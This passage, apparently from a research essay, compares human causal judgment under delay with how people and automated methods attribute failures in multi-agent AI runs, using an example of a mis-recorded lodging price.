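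Delay is likely to affect these judgments less than it does in the laboratory, because the steps of a trajectory differ in content. In the laboratory, one press of a space bar looked like any other, so people had little besides timing to help them judge which press had caused a flash. In one LongRCA run, an agent recorded a nightly price for lodging as the price for two nights. Later agents planned around this figure, and one of them corrected a different part of the budget but left the lodging total alone. Someone who knows that the price was per night can recognize the mistake and trace the wrong figure to the final plan, even if many steps separate the two.

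The steps between an error and a failure can help people identify the cause. Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the failure, although the agents usually did nothing about it. By contrast, in most laboratory tasks, events during the delay either competed with the true cause or gave no information about it.

Knowing how long a cause should take to produce its effect may matter in a similar way. A reader who knows that nobody checks a budget until the end will not be surprised that a wrong price stayed hidden for 80 steps. This resembles the benefit of an expected delay in the grenade experiments, except that the reader expects a check at a certain point rather than a usual number of seconds or steps. A reader without this knowledge may think the early step did no harm because no problem appeared for so long.

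The distinction between judging what causes an outcome in general and what caused it in a single case should apply to agents too. For example, Zhang, Yin and colleagues' three automated methods often blamed the wrong agent in a particular run, but all three correctly identified the agent most often at fault across the hand-built system's runs. That result could help a developer decide which component to improve, but it could not explain a particular failure.

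Mistakes cancel out in this way only if they are not all in the same direction. If human raters tended to blame whichever agent acts last, reading more runs would make them more confident in the wrong answer. The same is true of a live trainer. One press credited to the step next to the intended one does little damage among hundreds of presses. But if she regularly rewards the action she sees just before a good result, when an earlier one produced it, the agent will learn to repeat the wrong action.
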